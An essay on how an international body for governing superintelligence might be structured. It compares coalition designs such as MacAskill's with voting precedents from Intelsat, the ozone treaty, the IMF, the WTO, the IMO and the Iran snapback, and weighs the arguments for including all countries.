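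He also proposes physical checks, because a government that controlled the machines might ignore a vote. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could run it unless six of them agreed. Letting any founder use the switches alone would give New Zealand a veto over the whole project, but requiring several to act together would give the United States more time to seize the data centres on its own soil.

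### What happened at Intelsat

MacAskill copies much of this from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes its decision to take on partners mainly to rivalry with the Soviet Union, since a shared network would win more support in developing countries than one that Washington imposed. The satellites also needed ground stations abroad, so the United States would have needed other countries' consent anyway.

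Congress passed the founding law for Intelsat, the international satellite network, in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed temporary agreements in 1964. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. American negotiators had started with a small group because they expected it to be faster. But the company that managed the system for the American government had ordered the first satellite before the agreements were signed, so some of the speed came from having a leader that was ready to start.

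The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept it above 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a budget but not block it permanently. Members made most decisions unanimously, and the rules may have helped, since a European government that knew its veto would expire had less to gain from holding out.

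The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat partly because it was temporary. Talks on permanent terms opened in February 1969 and took 27 months to produce a text, which came into force in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended American management by 1979. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary too. But when the United States kept its promise to renegotiate, it gave up control of a telephone and television business. A government with most of the votes in a project that had built superintelligence would be giving up far more, and the other members might have no way to make it keep its word.

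Intelsat also lost its near-monopoly after a little over a decade, mostly because of its own members. Countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and undersea cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The members privatised it in 2001. A temporary monopoly could still be enough for AI, because MacAskill asks for at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, long enough to slow down at dangerous moments.

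The Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small and did Intelsat's members little harm, because two satellite networks can operate side by side. But the backers of a second superintelligence project could steal the first project's work, cut corners to catch up or start a war to avoid losing. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses, but argues that Intelsat is a useful model. Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control of a technology it leads, but much weaker evidence that a coalition can safely exclude its main rival.

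### Treaties made without the unwilling

Governments have also formed coalitions to escape a consensus rule. In October 1996, after consensus talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only partial limits on landmines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban in December 1997. They negotiated outside the UN, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and stayed out when it didn't get them. That December, 122 countries signed, and more than 160 eventually joined.

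Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and 107 countries adopted the treaty in May 2008. Even this coalition of willing countries made a concession to the United States, which wasn't a member, by letting members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons. That made it easier for American allies to join.

| Agreement | Time from first talks to agreed text | Among those outside |
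|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, temporary terms | About 2 years | Soviet Union |
| Intelsat, permanent terms | 27 months | Soviet Union |
| Landmine ban | 11 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munition ban | 15 months | United States, Russia, China, India |

Three of these four agreements took two years or less, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons by consensus since 2014 without starting treaty negotiations. The comparison favors coalitions because it leaves out any that collapsed before they produced a text. Even these four agreements may have been too slow for AI. The landmine ban was the fastest to reach a text, but it took another 17 months to come into force. In September 2026, Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

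The Mine Ban Treaty had a large effect on the countries that joined, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It probably doesn't deserve all the credit for American restraint, because Congress had already suspended landmine exports in 1992.

The restraint weakened when war came closer. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had kept the landmine ban for years, announced that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. The same thing could happen to an AI coalition that agreed to slow down. Its members would feel the most pressure to abandon the rules when they believed an outsider was about to overtake them, which is also when the rules would be most needed.

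The climate version of such a coalition is newer and looser. During COP30 in 2025, Colombia and the Netherlands invited willing countries to Santa Marta, a Colombian port that exports coal, to plan a move away from coal, oil and gas. Nearly 60 governments came in April 2026, but China, the United States, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not. The hosts presented the meeting as a complement to the UN talks, and the participants did not negotiate a binding treaty.

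Members of the Santa Marta group can share plans and lend to each other without asking Saudi Arabia, but they can't make the Saudis sell less oil. If they buy less, the price may fall and others may buy more. Their cuts would still reduce total emissions somewhat.

### Can a coalition govern risks outside its borders?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the former UN official Jordan Ryan (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers but not about the remedy. He points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would kill people whatever their government's alliances, and that an AI that escaped control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Managing such risks requires seeing what is happening wherever the dangerous work goes on, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust. It also requires legitimacy, because people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.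 Ryan argues that a closed group will struggle with both.

Ryan's example is nuclear weapons, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections covered rivals as well as allies. He adds that Amodei mentions developing countries only as possible recipients of the coalition's benefits, although countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences have the most to fear from AI-assisted attacks.

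The need for verification is a strong reason to include China in a coalition, but a much weaker reason to include other countries. A coalition that includes the United States already contains most of the leading developers and could inspect them without the agreement of Brazil or Nigeria. Adding those countries might be fairer, but it would reveal little about dangerous training runs unless they had large data centres. If training dangerous systems became much cheaper, however, inspectors would need access to many more countries, and the coalition would have given those countries little reason to let them in.

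A coalition also has some power over countries that didn't write its rules. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so members could refuse chips to a government that wouldn't accept inspection. Ryan would say this coercion produces grudging cooperation at best. But a UN inspectorate would probably rely on much the same threat, because it would have no chips of its own to withhold.

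His nuclear example also supports starting with a small group. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, presented identical drafts to other governments in August 1967, and then made concessions to win wider support. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Unlike the allies Amodei would begin with, however, the two drafters were rivals.

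Ryan acknowledges a difficulty with his own position, which is that governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, only for the United States to reject the draft in 2001. He concludes that work on verifying AI rules should begin early. He wants the UN General Assembly to open talks on verification, the most exposed countries to help set testing standards, and arms-control experts to design methods that work between rivals. He also wants a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The Assembly could start the talks by majority vote, but the certifying body would need power over American companies, which the American government has refused to give to any world institution.

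### Would leaving China out speed up the race?

The United States and its allies could slow their own developers only as much as their lead over China allowed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had just delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which by his estimate uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. OpenAI took a similar step, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). MacAskill thinks even a short pause during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable, and he wants the project to run much larger training runs than its competitors so that it has time for one. But if safety requires a delay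 of two or three years, a coalition without China can't provide it unless its lead grows a lot.

The main way for democracies to widen their lead over China is to deny it chips, though Anthropic says their lead in computing power is already substantial and they should mainly avoid squandering it. Denying chips also gives China a reason to distrust any offer to slow down together. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of "fearmongering" after his September essay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quoted the state newspaper China Daily as saying that "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Both the ministry and the newspaper have an interest in ending the chip controls, and Amodei,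 whose company competes with Chinese developers, has an interest in keeping them. Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China, but he puts this last of his three steps, after measures inside companies and coordination among democracies.

MacAskill tries to make staying outside the coalition bearable. A non-member that stopped training the most advanced AI and didn't attack members would be "in good standing". It would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that didn't meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. China could buy shares and join. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make that more likely, although Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

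This could be a good deal for a small country, which probably had no chance of building AGI anyway. It looks like a poor deal for China. Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be split equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project's profits, against 52 per cent for the United States. If China instead bought all 23 per cent on offer, the United States could still outvote it on every ordinary decision. The promise about sovereignty might be worth more to China than the money, but it would have to trust a board that its main rival controlled.

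In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, which is close to what good standing would mean. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. A threat might lead China to negotiate, but it might also persuade Chinese leaders that they need their own AGI as soon as possible.

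A small coalition can include rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the computing power used to train AI and check each other by tracking chips, while leaving today's useful AI available. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends starting more modestly, with the two governments using their new dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Including China means giving up Amodei's requirement that members share democratic values, but it brings in both of the countries whose restraint matters most. This approach would involve consulting far fewer governments than a UN treaty, but neither country has yet shown much willingness to fall behind the other.

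## Can everyone be included without everyone having a veto?

A coalition can remove vetoes by leaving countries out, but a world body could include them and change the voting rule instead. Membership and voting rules are separate choices, though opponents of humanity-wide governance often treat them as one. ITER stalled with only seven members because they required unanimity, while the UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority with 193. The General Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, however, and an AI body would need to make some binding decisions. Several organisations that include nearly every country have found ways to do this without unanimous consent.

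### Tightening the ozone rules

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments knew they might need to tighten its first limits, so they included a quick procedure called an adjustment. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes, and the secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before governments meet. The parties must try for consensus, but if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. About six months later, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

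Originally the countries in favour also had to account for at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which protected the United States and Western Europe. A 1990 amendment (published by the UN Environment Programme) replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. About 150 of the 198 parties count as developing, so they have two-thirds of the votes by themselves. Because of the separate majorities, about 25 developed countries together can block a decision, but no single country can.

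UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the many times governments have adjusted the limits. In 1995 they tightened the cap on HCFCs, which had replaced more destructive chemicals called CFCs. One part of the formula fell from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of a country's earlier CFC consumption, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The parties seem never to have needed a vote. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts, but cheap substitutes also made agreement much easier, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

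An adjustment can change limits only on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new group takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, which warm the climate, but the United States didn't ratify that amendment until 2022. An AI treaty with the same procedure could quickly lower a limit on computing power but would be much slower to restrict a dangerous training method that the treaty's negotiators hadn't foreseen.

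### Votes in proportion to money

The IMF divides 5.502 per cent of its votes equally among its members. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the Fund's own unit of account. According to the IMF, this gave the United States 421,961 votes in 2012 and Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, 755. Tuvalu had about fifty times as many votes per person as the United States, but no decision depended on its consent.

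Major changes at the IMF need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023), so the American governor must have voted in favour. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of the quotas consent in writing, and Congress must approve American consent, as the Congressional Research Service (2015) explained during the dispute over the previous increase.

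By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, with about 17.4 per cent, had not. The threshold couldn't be reached without it, because the other 58 members that hadn't consented held less than 10 per cent. In May 2026 the Fund's board moved the deadline again, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The delay has probably done limited harm so far, because most lenders extended their loans to the Fund and the board can move the deadline by a simple majority.

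The American veto may also help keep the United States in the Fund. Donald Trump has withdrawn the country from 66 international bodies but not from the IMF. Votes there depend on financial contributions, as GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) points out. The IMF also scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from his administration. This is only one case, and the United States might have stayed anyway because the Fund lends to governments Washington wants to help, such as Argentina's.

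### Trade rulings that the loser can't block

Under the agreement that preceded the WTO, members adopted trade rulings by consensus, so the country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, object. Trade lawyers call this reverse consensus, and it makes adoption practically automatic.

Reverse consensus applies at most stages of a WTO dispute. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). An objection can block a panel only the first time. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless Brazil joins a consensus against it. If the two countries can't agree on the panel's members, the WTO's director-general can choose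 them. Permission to retaliate against a country that ignores a ruling is almost as automatic.

But members still appoint the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. The WTO can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can block the ruling by appealing to the empty body. Governments have done this 25 times, according to the WTO's legal director in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). At the November meeting, 132 members asked for the 102nd time to fill the seats, and the United States again refused.

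The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, and its delegation says it has identified 56 examples. Even if that is exaggerated, the WTO had no practical way to correct its judges. Members could overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. Blocking appointments was probably the most effective option for a government that thought the judges were rewriting the treaty.

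The rest of the system still partly works. Members have filed 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing governments choose not to appeal. Others use a substitute appeals arrangement, which now covers 62 members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, as The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports. The EU, China and Japan take part, but the United States doesn't.

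The WTO also had a rule that lapsed unless members renewed it by consensus. From 1998, members agreed not to charge customs duties on digital products such as software and films. Rich countries wanted to make this permanent, while developing countries worried about lost revenue. The members failed to agree in Cameroon, and the rule ended on 30 March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian. By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed to continue it among themselves. An AI safety rule that lapsed this way might not survive among a minority of countries, because those that dropped it could develop AI faster than those that kept it.

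### Sanctions that return without a vote

The Iran snapback reversed the usual default in the Security Council. Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them.

Russia and China voted for this in 2015, probably because the target was Iran, they had voted for the same sanctions before, and the mechanism expired after ten years. The resolution left some doubt about who could use the mechanism. In August 2020 the United States, which had quit the deal two years earlier, claimed the right to restore the sanctions, but thirteen of the fifteen Council members rejected the claim.

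After the European complaint, the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025 without a vote. Britain says they bind every UN member. Russia argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and left no legal basis for further Council action, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The expert panel needed approved members and a new mandate, and Russia and China refused both. As at the WTO, the decision took effect automatically, but countries could still block the appointments needed to carry it out.

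France has said it will study how to enforce the sanctions on Iran. Governments could set up a monitoring team outside the Security Council, as they did after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). The team could report violations, but it couldn't make Russia or China stop trading with Iran.

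### Shipping rules that pass through silence

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, counts silence as consent. A committee adopts changes to its main pollution treaty by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The parties then have at least ten months to object. A change fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later. According to the shipping association BIMCO (2025), this procedure, called tacit acceptance, lets shipowners know when new rules will start, which is at least 16 months after adoption.

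Amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of governments, and none of the six sets adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances. Many governments presumably had no objection but never finished the paperwork. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, which lets an amendment take effect unless enough governments object, and amendments have come into force regularly since.

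A state can escape a pollution rule by objecting to it. But other countries apply the rule to every ship that enters their ports, so the state's shipowners benefit only if their ships avoid those ports.

The IMO has struggled to use this procedure on climate. In April 2025, 63 states voted for and 16 against a plan to charge ships for emissions above a limit, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Members were due to adopt it that October. The United States threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026), and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

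Countries didn't vote on the plan in 2026 either. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the December meeting approved a weaker text as the likely basis for further talks. The new text would start with one emissions limit instead of two, and might let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. The measures would now start in 2029 at the earliest.

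Nobody had a veto over the plan, so the episode shows that a powerful government can delay and weaken a rule under majority voting by threatening countries that might vote yes. Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of threats against Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. These three countries register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage and earn money from it, so their support is valuable and they are easy to threaten.

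Several governments also tried to stop the IMO from counting silence as acceptance. They proposed that future amendments should need explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, together representing at least half of world tonnage, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*. That would bring back much the same method that failed in the 1960s.

### When do governments give up a veto?

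A state that would lose its veto usually has to agree to the change, and it has little reason to agree if it expects to lose the votes that follow. The oil exporters used this advantage in the dispute over Rule 42 in the climate talks. Even a state that has agreed can later ignore a decision or leave. The few cases where governments gave up a veto have several things in common, but they are all successes, so they can't show how often governments refused.

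Governments have accepted such rules when they wanted to bind other governments. The United States pushed for reverse consensus at the WTO, which took away each country's power to block rulings, because other countries kept blocking rulings it had won. Its trading partners accepted partly to stop it from punishing them unilaterally under Section 301, an American trade law. Brazil is now challenging duties imposed under Section 301, so America's partners no longer get much of what they bargained for.

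Narrow powers also help, because a government can estimate the worst that could happen to it. An ozone adjustment can tighten a limit but can't regulate the rest of a country's industry, and the snapback could only restore old sanctions on one country. The worst case is much harder to estimate if a board can decide anything about superintelligence.

A country can also be worse off staying out of an agreement than joining and being outvoted. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that don't join, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Access to chips and powerful models might play the same role in an AI agreement, but it would be a much stronger incentive for a country without its own AI industry than for the United States, which already has both.

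Powerful states usually keep some protection against being outvoted, such as a blocking share of votes at the IMF or the right to withdraw. If they lose one protection, they may find another, as the United States did when it blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body. Great powers seem most likely to accept majority rule on technical matters, where losing a vote does them little harm, and least likely to accept it where they fear for their security.

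### Matching the rule to the decision on AI

An AI body could therefore use different rules for different decisions. The table is a proposal based on these cases, and no AI body has tried it. Figures such as 60 days are starting points.

| Decision | Suitable rule | If members can't agree | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test standards | Two-thirds adopt an update, which takes effect after six months unless a third object | The old tests continue | Shipping rules |
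| Emergency halts | Inspectors order one immediately for 60 days. A majority can lift it early and two-thirds can extend it | The halt runs for 60 days | Iran snapback |
| Appointing inspectors | Majority vote, with current inspectors staying until successors start | An independent official appoints them | WTO panels |
| Sharing of benefits | The founding treaty sets a formula. Changes need majorities of both the countries that pay and those that receive | The old formula continues | Ozone adjustments |
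| Irreversible choices, such as a superintelligence's basic instructions | Nine-tenths of states, with nine-tenths of the world's people, in two votes a year apart | Nobody makes the choice | IMF's 85 per cent, but stricter |

MacAskill makes a similar division in his project, requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for major ones. The idea comes from Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off, which implies that a group should require more votes when a decision could do more harm to the people who are outvoted.

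Tacit acceptance suits tests because they need frequent updates as AI changes quickly, and members can correct a bad test later. A rule that lapsed unless everyone renewed it, like the one on digital duties, would work badly for tests.

An emergency halt has to take effect before governments debate it, because the snapback's 30 days would be far too slow for an AI system that was escaping control. But a government could abuse quick halts by pressing the inspectors to stop a rival's company. The treaty would have to define the warning signs in advance and say who may act on them, a point Resolution 2231 left open enough for the American claim of 2020. It would also have to say what happens after 60 days. If extending the halt took a two-thirds vote, a friendly bloc could let a dangerous project restart, whereas if lifting it took two-thirds, a hostile bloc could keep a safe project shut. Shutting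 down a safe project is probably the less harmful mistake, but the United States would be unlikely to join a treaty that kept halts in place until two-thirds lifted them. The table therefore uses the weaker rule, under which a halt ends unless two-thirds vote to extend it.

Requiring separate majorities of payers and recipients for decisions on benefits would stop recipients from voting themselves more money and payers from cutting the total. Donors wanted similar protection in the climate talks. MacAskill's split, half in equal shares and half by population, could be a starting formula for sharing the benefits.

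Under the rule for irreversible choices, up to 19 of the 193 UN members could refuse without blocking a decision. But China and India each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so either could block a decision alone, while the United States, with about 4 per cent, could not. The American government would surely demand the same power. The rule also assumes that nobody can make the choice elsewhere. A failed vote would not protect anyone if a company outside the body could still build superintelligence.

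The ozone treaty's second majority is harder to copy for decisions that restrict AI developers. That majority works because the treaty counts about 50 countries as developed, so none has a veto. Only a few countries have companies that build the most capable AI. If the second majority were counted among only the United States and China, it would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding countries that make chips or chip-making machines, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would let the others outvote the United States, giving it a strong reason to stay out.

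The most likely version of a body that includes everyone is therefore one where the United States and China can each block rules on their own developers and no other country can block anything alone. Such a body could have started negotiations on autonomous weapons over Russia's objection, but it could not have made the United States accept the result.

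## What is lost if most of humanity has no say?

If only the United States and China can block rules on their own developers, a majority can overrule the other 191 governments. In a coalition like MacAskill's, most of those governments would start with no votes. How much that matters depends on the purpose of a vote, and supporters of inclusion name five.

### Living on someone else's goodwill

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them personally. Philip Pettit went further in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master still isn't free, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By that standard, nine countries that controlled superintelligence would dominate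 everyone else even if they shared its benefits and kept every promise.

The economist Amartya Sen gave this worry some empirical support by observing that no major famine has happened in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press. He argued that governments act in time when they face voters and critical newspapers. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under a British government that Bengalis could not vote out, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence. But Sen's evidence concerns elections, which can remove a government, and one seat among 193 would give a country much less power over a world AI board.

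A veto protects a country much better than a vote does, but only against the body's own actions, not against a company or government that ignores the body. If every government had a veto, the government with the most dangerous AI project would have one too.

Physical control over the model might protect outsiders better than either. If MacAskill's project gave pieces of its trained model to countries outside the coalition as well as to the founders, those countries would depend less on the coalition's goodwill.

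### Being wrong about values

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should take several moral theories seriously when they act, because they can't be sure which is right. Most societies in 1700 accepted some form of slavery. If a few governments had been able to write their values into a superintelligence then, it might still be defending slavery now. A group with a wider range of views is more likely to include someone who sees such a mistake, which matters most when nobody can undo the choice.

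How much a coalition would lose depends on how moral views are spread. Suppose one person in a million everywhere holds some neglected insight. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people, so about 760 of them would hold it. That is fewer than the roughly 8,200 worldwide, but enough that the coalition would not miss the insight. But views also cluster by religion and culture. Muslims make up about a quarter of humanity and only 2 or 3 per cent of the founders' populations, so a coalition could leave out most of a tradition's followers.

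Forethought still expects the gains from including everyone to be small, partly because most beings that matter morally (future people, animals and digital minds) would have no vote either way. That is a good reason to find ways to represent them too, but it does little to justify excluding billions of people who could speak for themselves.

The more serious problem is that a wider range of views includes more bad ones. A majority of humanity can be wrong, and its mistake might be harder to challenge because everyone had taken part. A small group could also keep options open by refusing to lock anything in. Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary because people would design a better one after more thought, with help from advanced AI. But the temporary rulers would also decide whom to invite to the next round. This argument therefore supports inclusion much more strongly for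 irreversible choices than for routine ones.

### Deals between people who want different things

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes how people with different values can both gain from a deal. A vegetarian who cares little about poverty might agree to give to a poverty charity if one of its donors stops eating meat, and each would think the world is better for it.

The gains from compromise could be enormous if advanced AI opened up far more resources. Suppose one group mostly wants to protect wild places on Earth, while another mostly wants to settle other planets. The first values control of Earth at 90 points and control of space at 10, and the second values them the other way round. If the first group decides everything, it gets 100 points and the second gets none. If they split control of each equally, each group gets 50. If the first takes Earth and the second takes space, each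 gets 90.

But the first group gives up 10 points in that last deal, so it has no selfish reason to agree if it already controls everything. The weaker side usually needs something to withhold, such as a vote or a supply of chips, and a right to be consulted probably won't be enough.

People who can block a deal can also make threats, and a group might gain most by threatening to do whatever others find most horrible. Some values are also hard to compromise on, so someone who thinks it is monstrous to create digital minds anywhere won't accept a promise to keep them off Earth. And a coalition could trade with outsiders without giving them seats, as in MacAskill's offer to countries "in good standing", though the coalition would then largely set the terms.

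### Consent and the 118 countries

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody may rule free people without their consent. Many modern philosophers defend the looser idea that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. Superintelligence could affect everyone alive.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. A press release about the work, covered in the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warned that AI's effects might be "imposed on most people without their having any say".

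The first number is less striking than it looks because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The 118 is more informative, although Tuvalu and Nigeria each count as one country. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all belonged to at least one initiative through the G20, so the missing countries had a smaller share of the world's people than of its states. The advisory body also left out a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every country had supported.

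World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated the 2024 count of seven. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, said that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice, which is a looser measure than membership. Since then every government has gained a place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, which has no power to direct companies.

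In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to giving everyone affected by a decision a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The example works because the men have no claim on her. People have a much better claim against a project that might kill them or end their country's independence.

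Requiring everyone's consent is too strict, because someone will object to any arrangement. Doing nothing also lacks consent, since nobody asked Kenyans whether they accept a race between American and Chinese companies. Fairness requires only that people who bear the risks have some real influence over them.

### Do people follow rules they helped to make?

In arguing against a closed coalition, Ryan assumes that people comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Some field studies support this. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But communities that make rules together may have been more cooperative to begin with.

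Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided that problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a student met another member of the group and chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one did, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10, so a student earned more by defecting whatever the other did.

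Each group then voted on whether to fine students who defected while their partner cooperated. The fine would cut the defector's payoff from 60 points to 48, so a student whose partner cooperated would earn more by cooperating too. A computer randomly either counted the votes or chose for the group, and the students were told which. They then played ten more rounds. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group or the computer had chosen it.

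| Share who cooperated in the first round under the fine | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 72% | 50% |
| Students who voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The first row exaggerates the effect, because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. The second row avoids this, and its gap is still large. Students might also have cooperated because they learned from the result that others in their group wanted the fine. To check, the researchers ran the experiment with 148 more students and told some of them that at least two of the four people in their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, 62.5 per cent of the supporters who had been told this cooperated, so the information explained only about a fifth of the gap.

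The third row matters most for world politics, because a world body would worry mainly about the governments it had outvoted. At first, opponents of the fine cooperated no more when their own group had chosen it than when it hadn't. They cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but the difference faded. In a later experiment, reported in *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation*, a democratic choice instead had an especially strong effect on those who hadn't wanted the change, while a rule chosen by a randomly appointed leader worked no better than one the experimenters imposed.

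The effect also depends on the kind of task. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed it in the 2010 data, but found that voting on how they were paid didn't make students solve more sums when their pay depended only on their own work. This suggests that a vote helps when people's best choice depends on what others do. Slowing a race to superintelligence is such a case, since each side might hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

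Even a good vote may not lead people who come later to follow its result. In *Inherited Institutions*, players who inherited a rule chosen by an earlier group cooperated no more than if the rule had been imposed at random. They did cooperate less when the earlier group had voted against the rule. If this carries over to AI, broad participation in the founding decision would do little to make later generations follow it.

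Letting people choose also has a drawback, because they may choose badly. In the 2010 experiment, 47 per cent of students voted against the fine. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a review of such experiments, finds that people tend to cooperate more under rules they chose, but many never adopt the rule and then often do poorly, so it doesn't conclude that letting people choose is better. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman say it is unclear how far their results apply to a state or nation. It is even less clear how far they apply to 193 governments.

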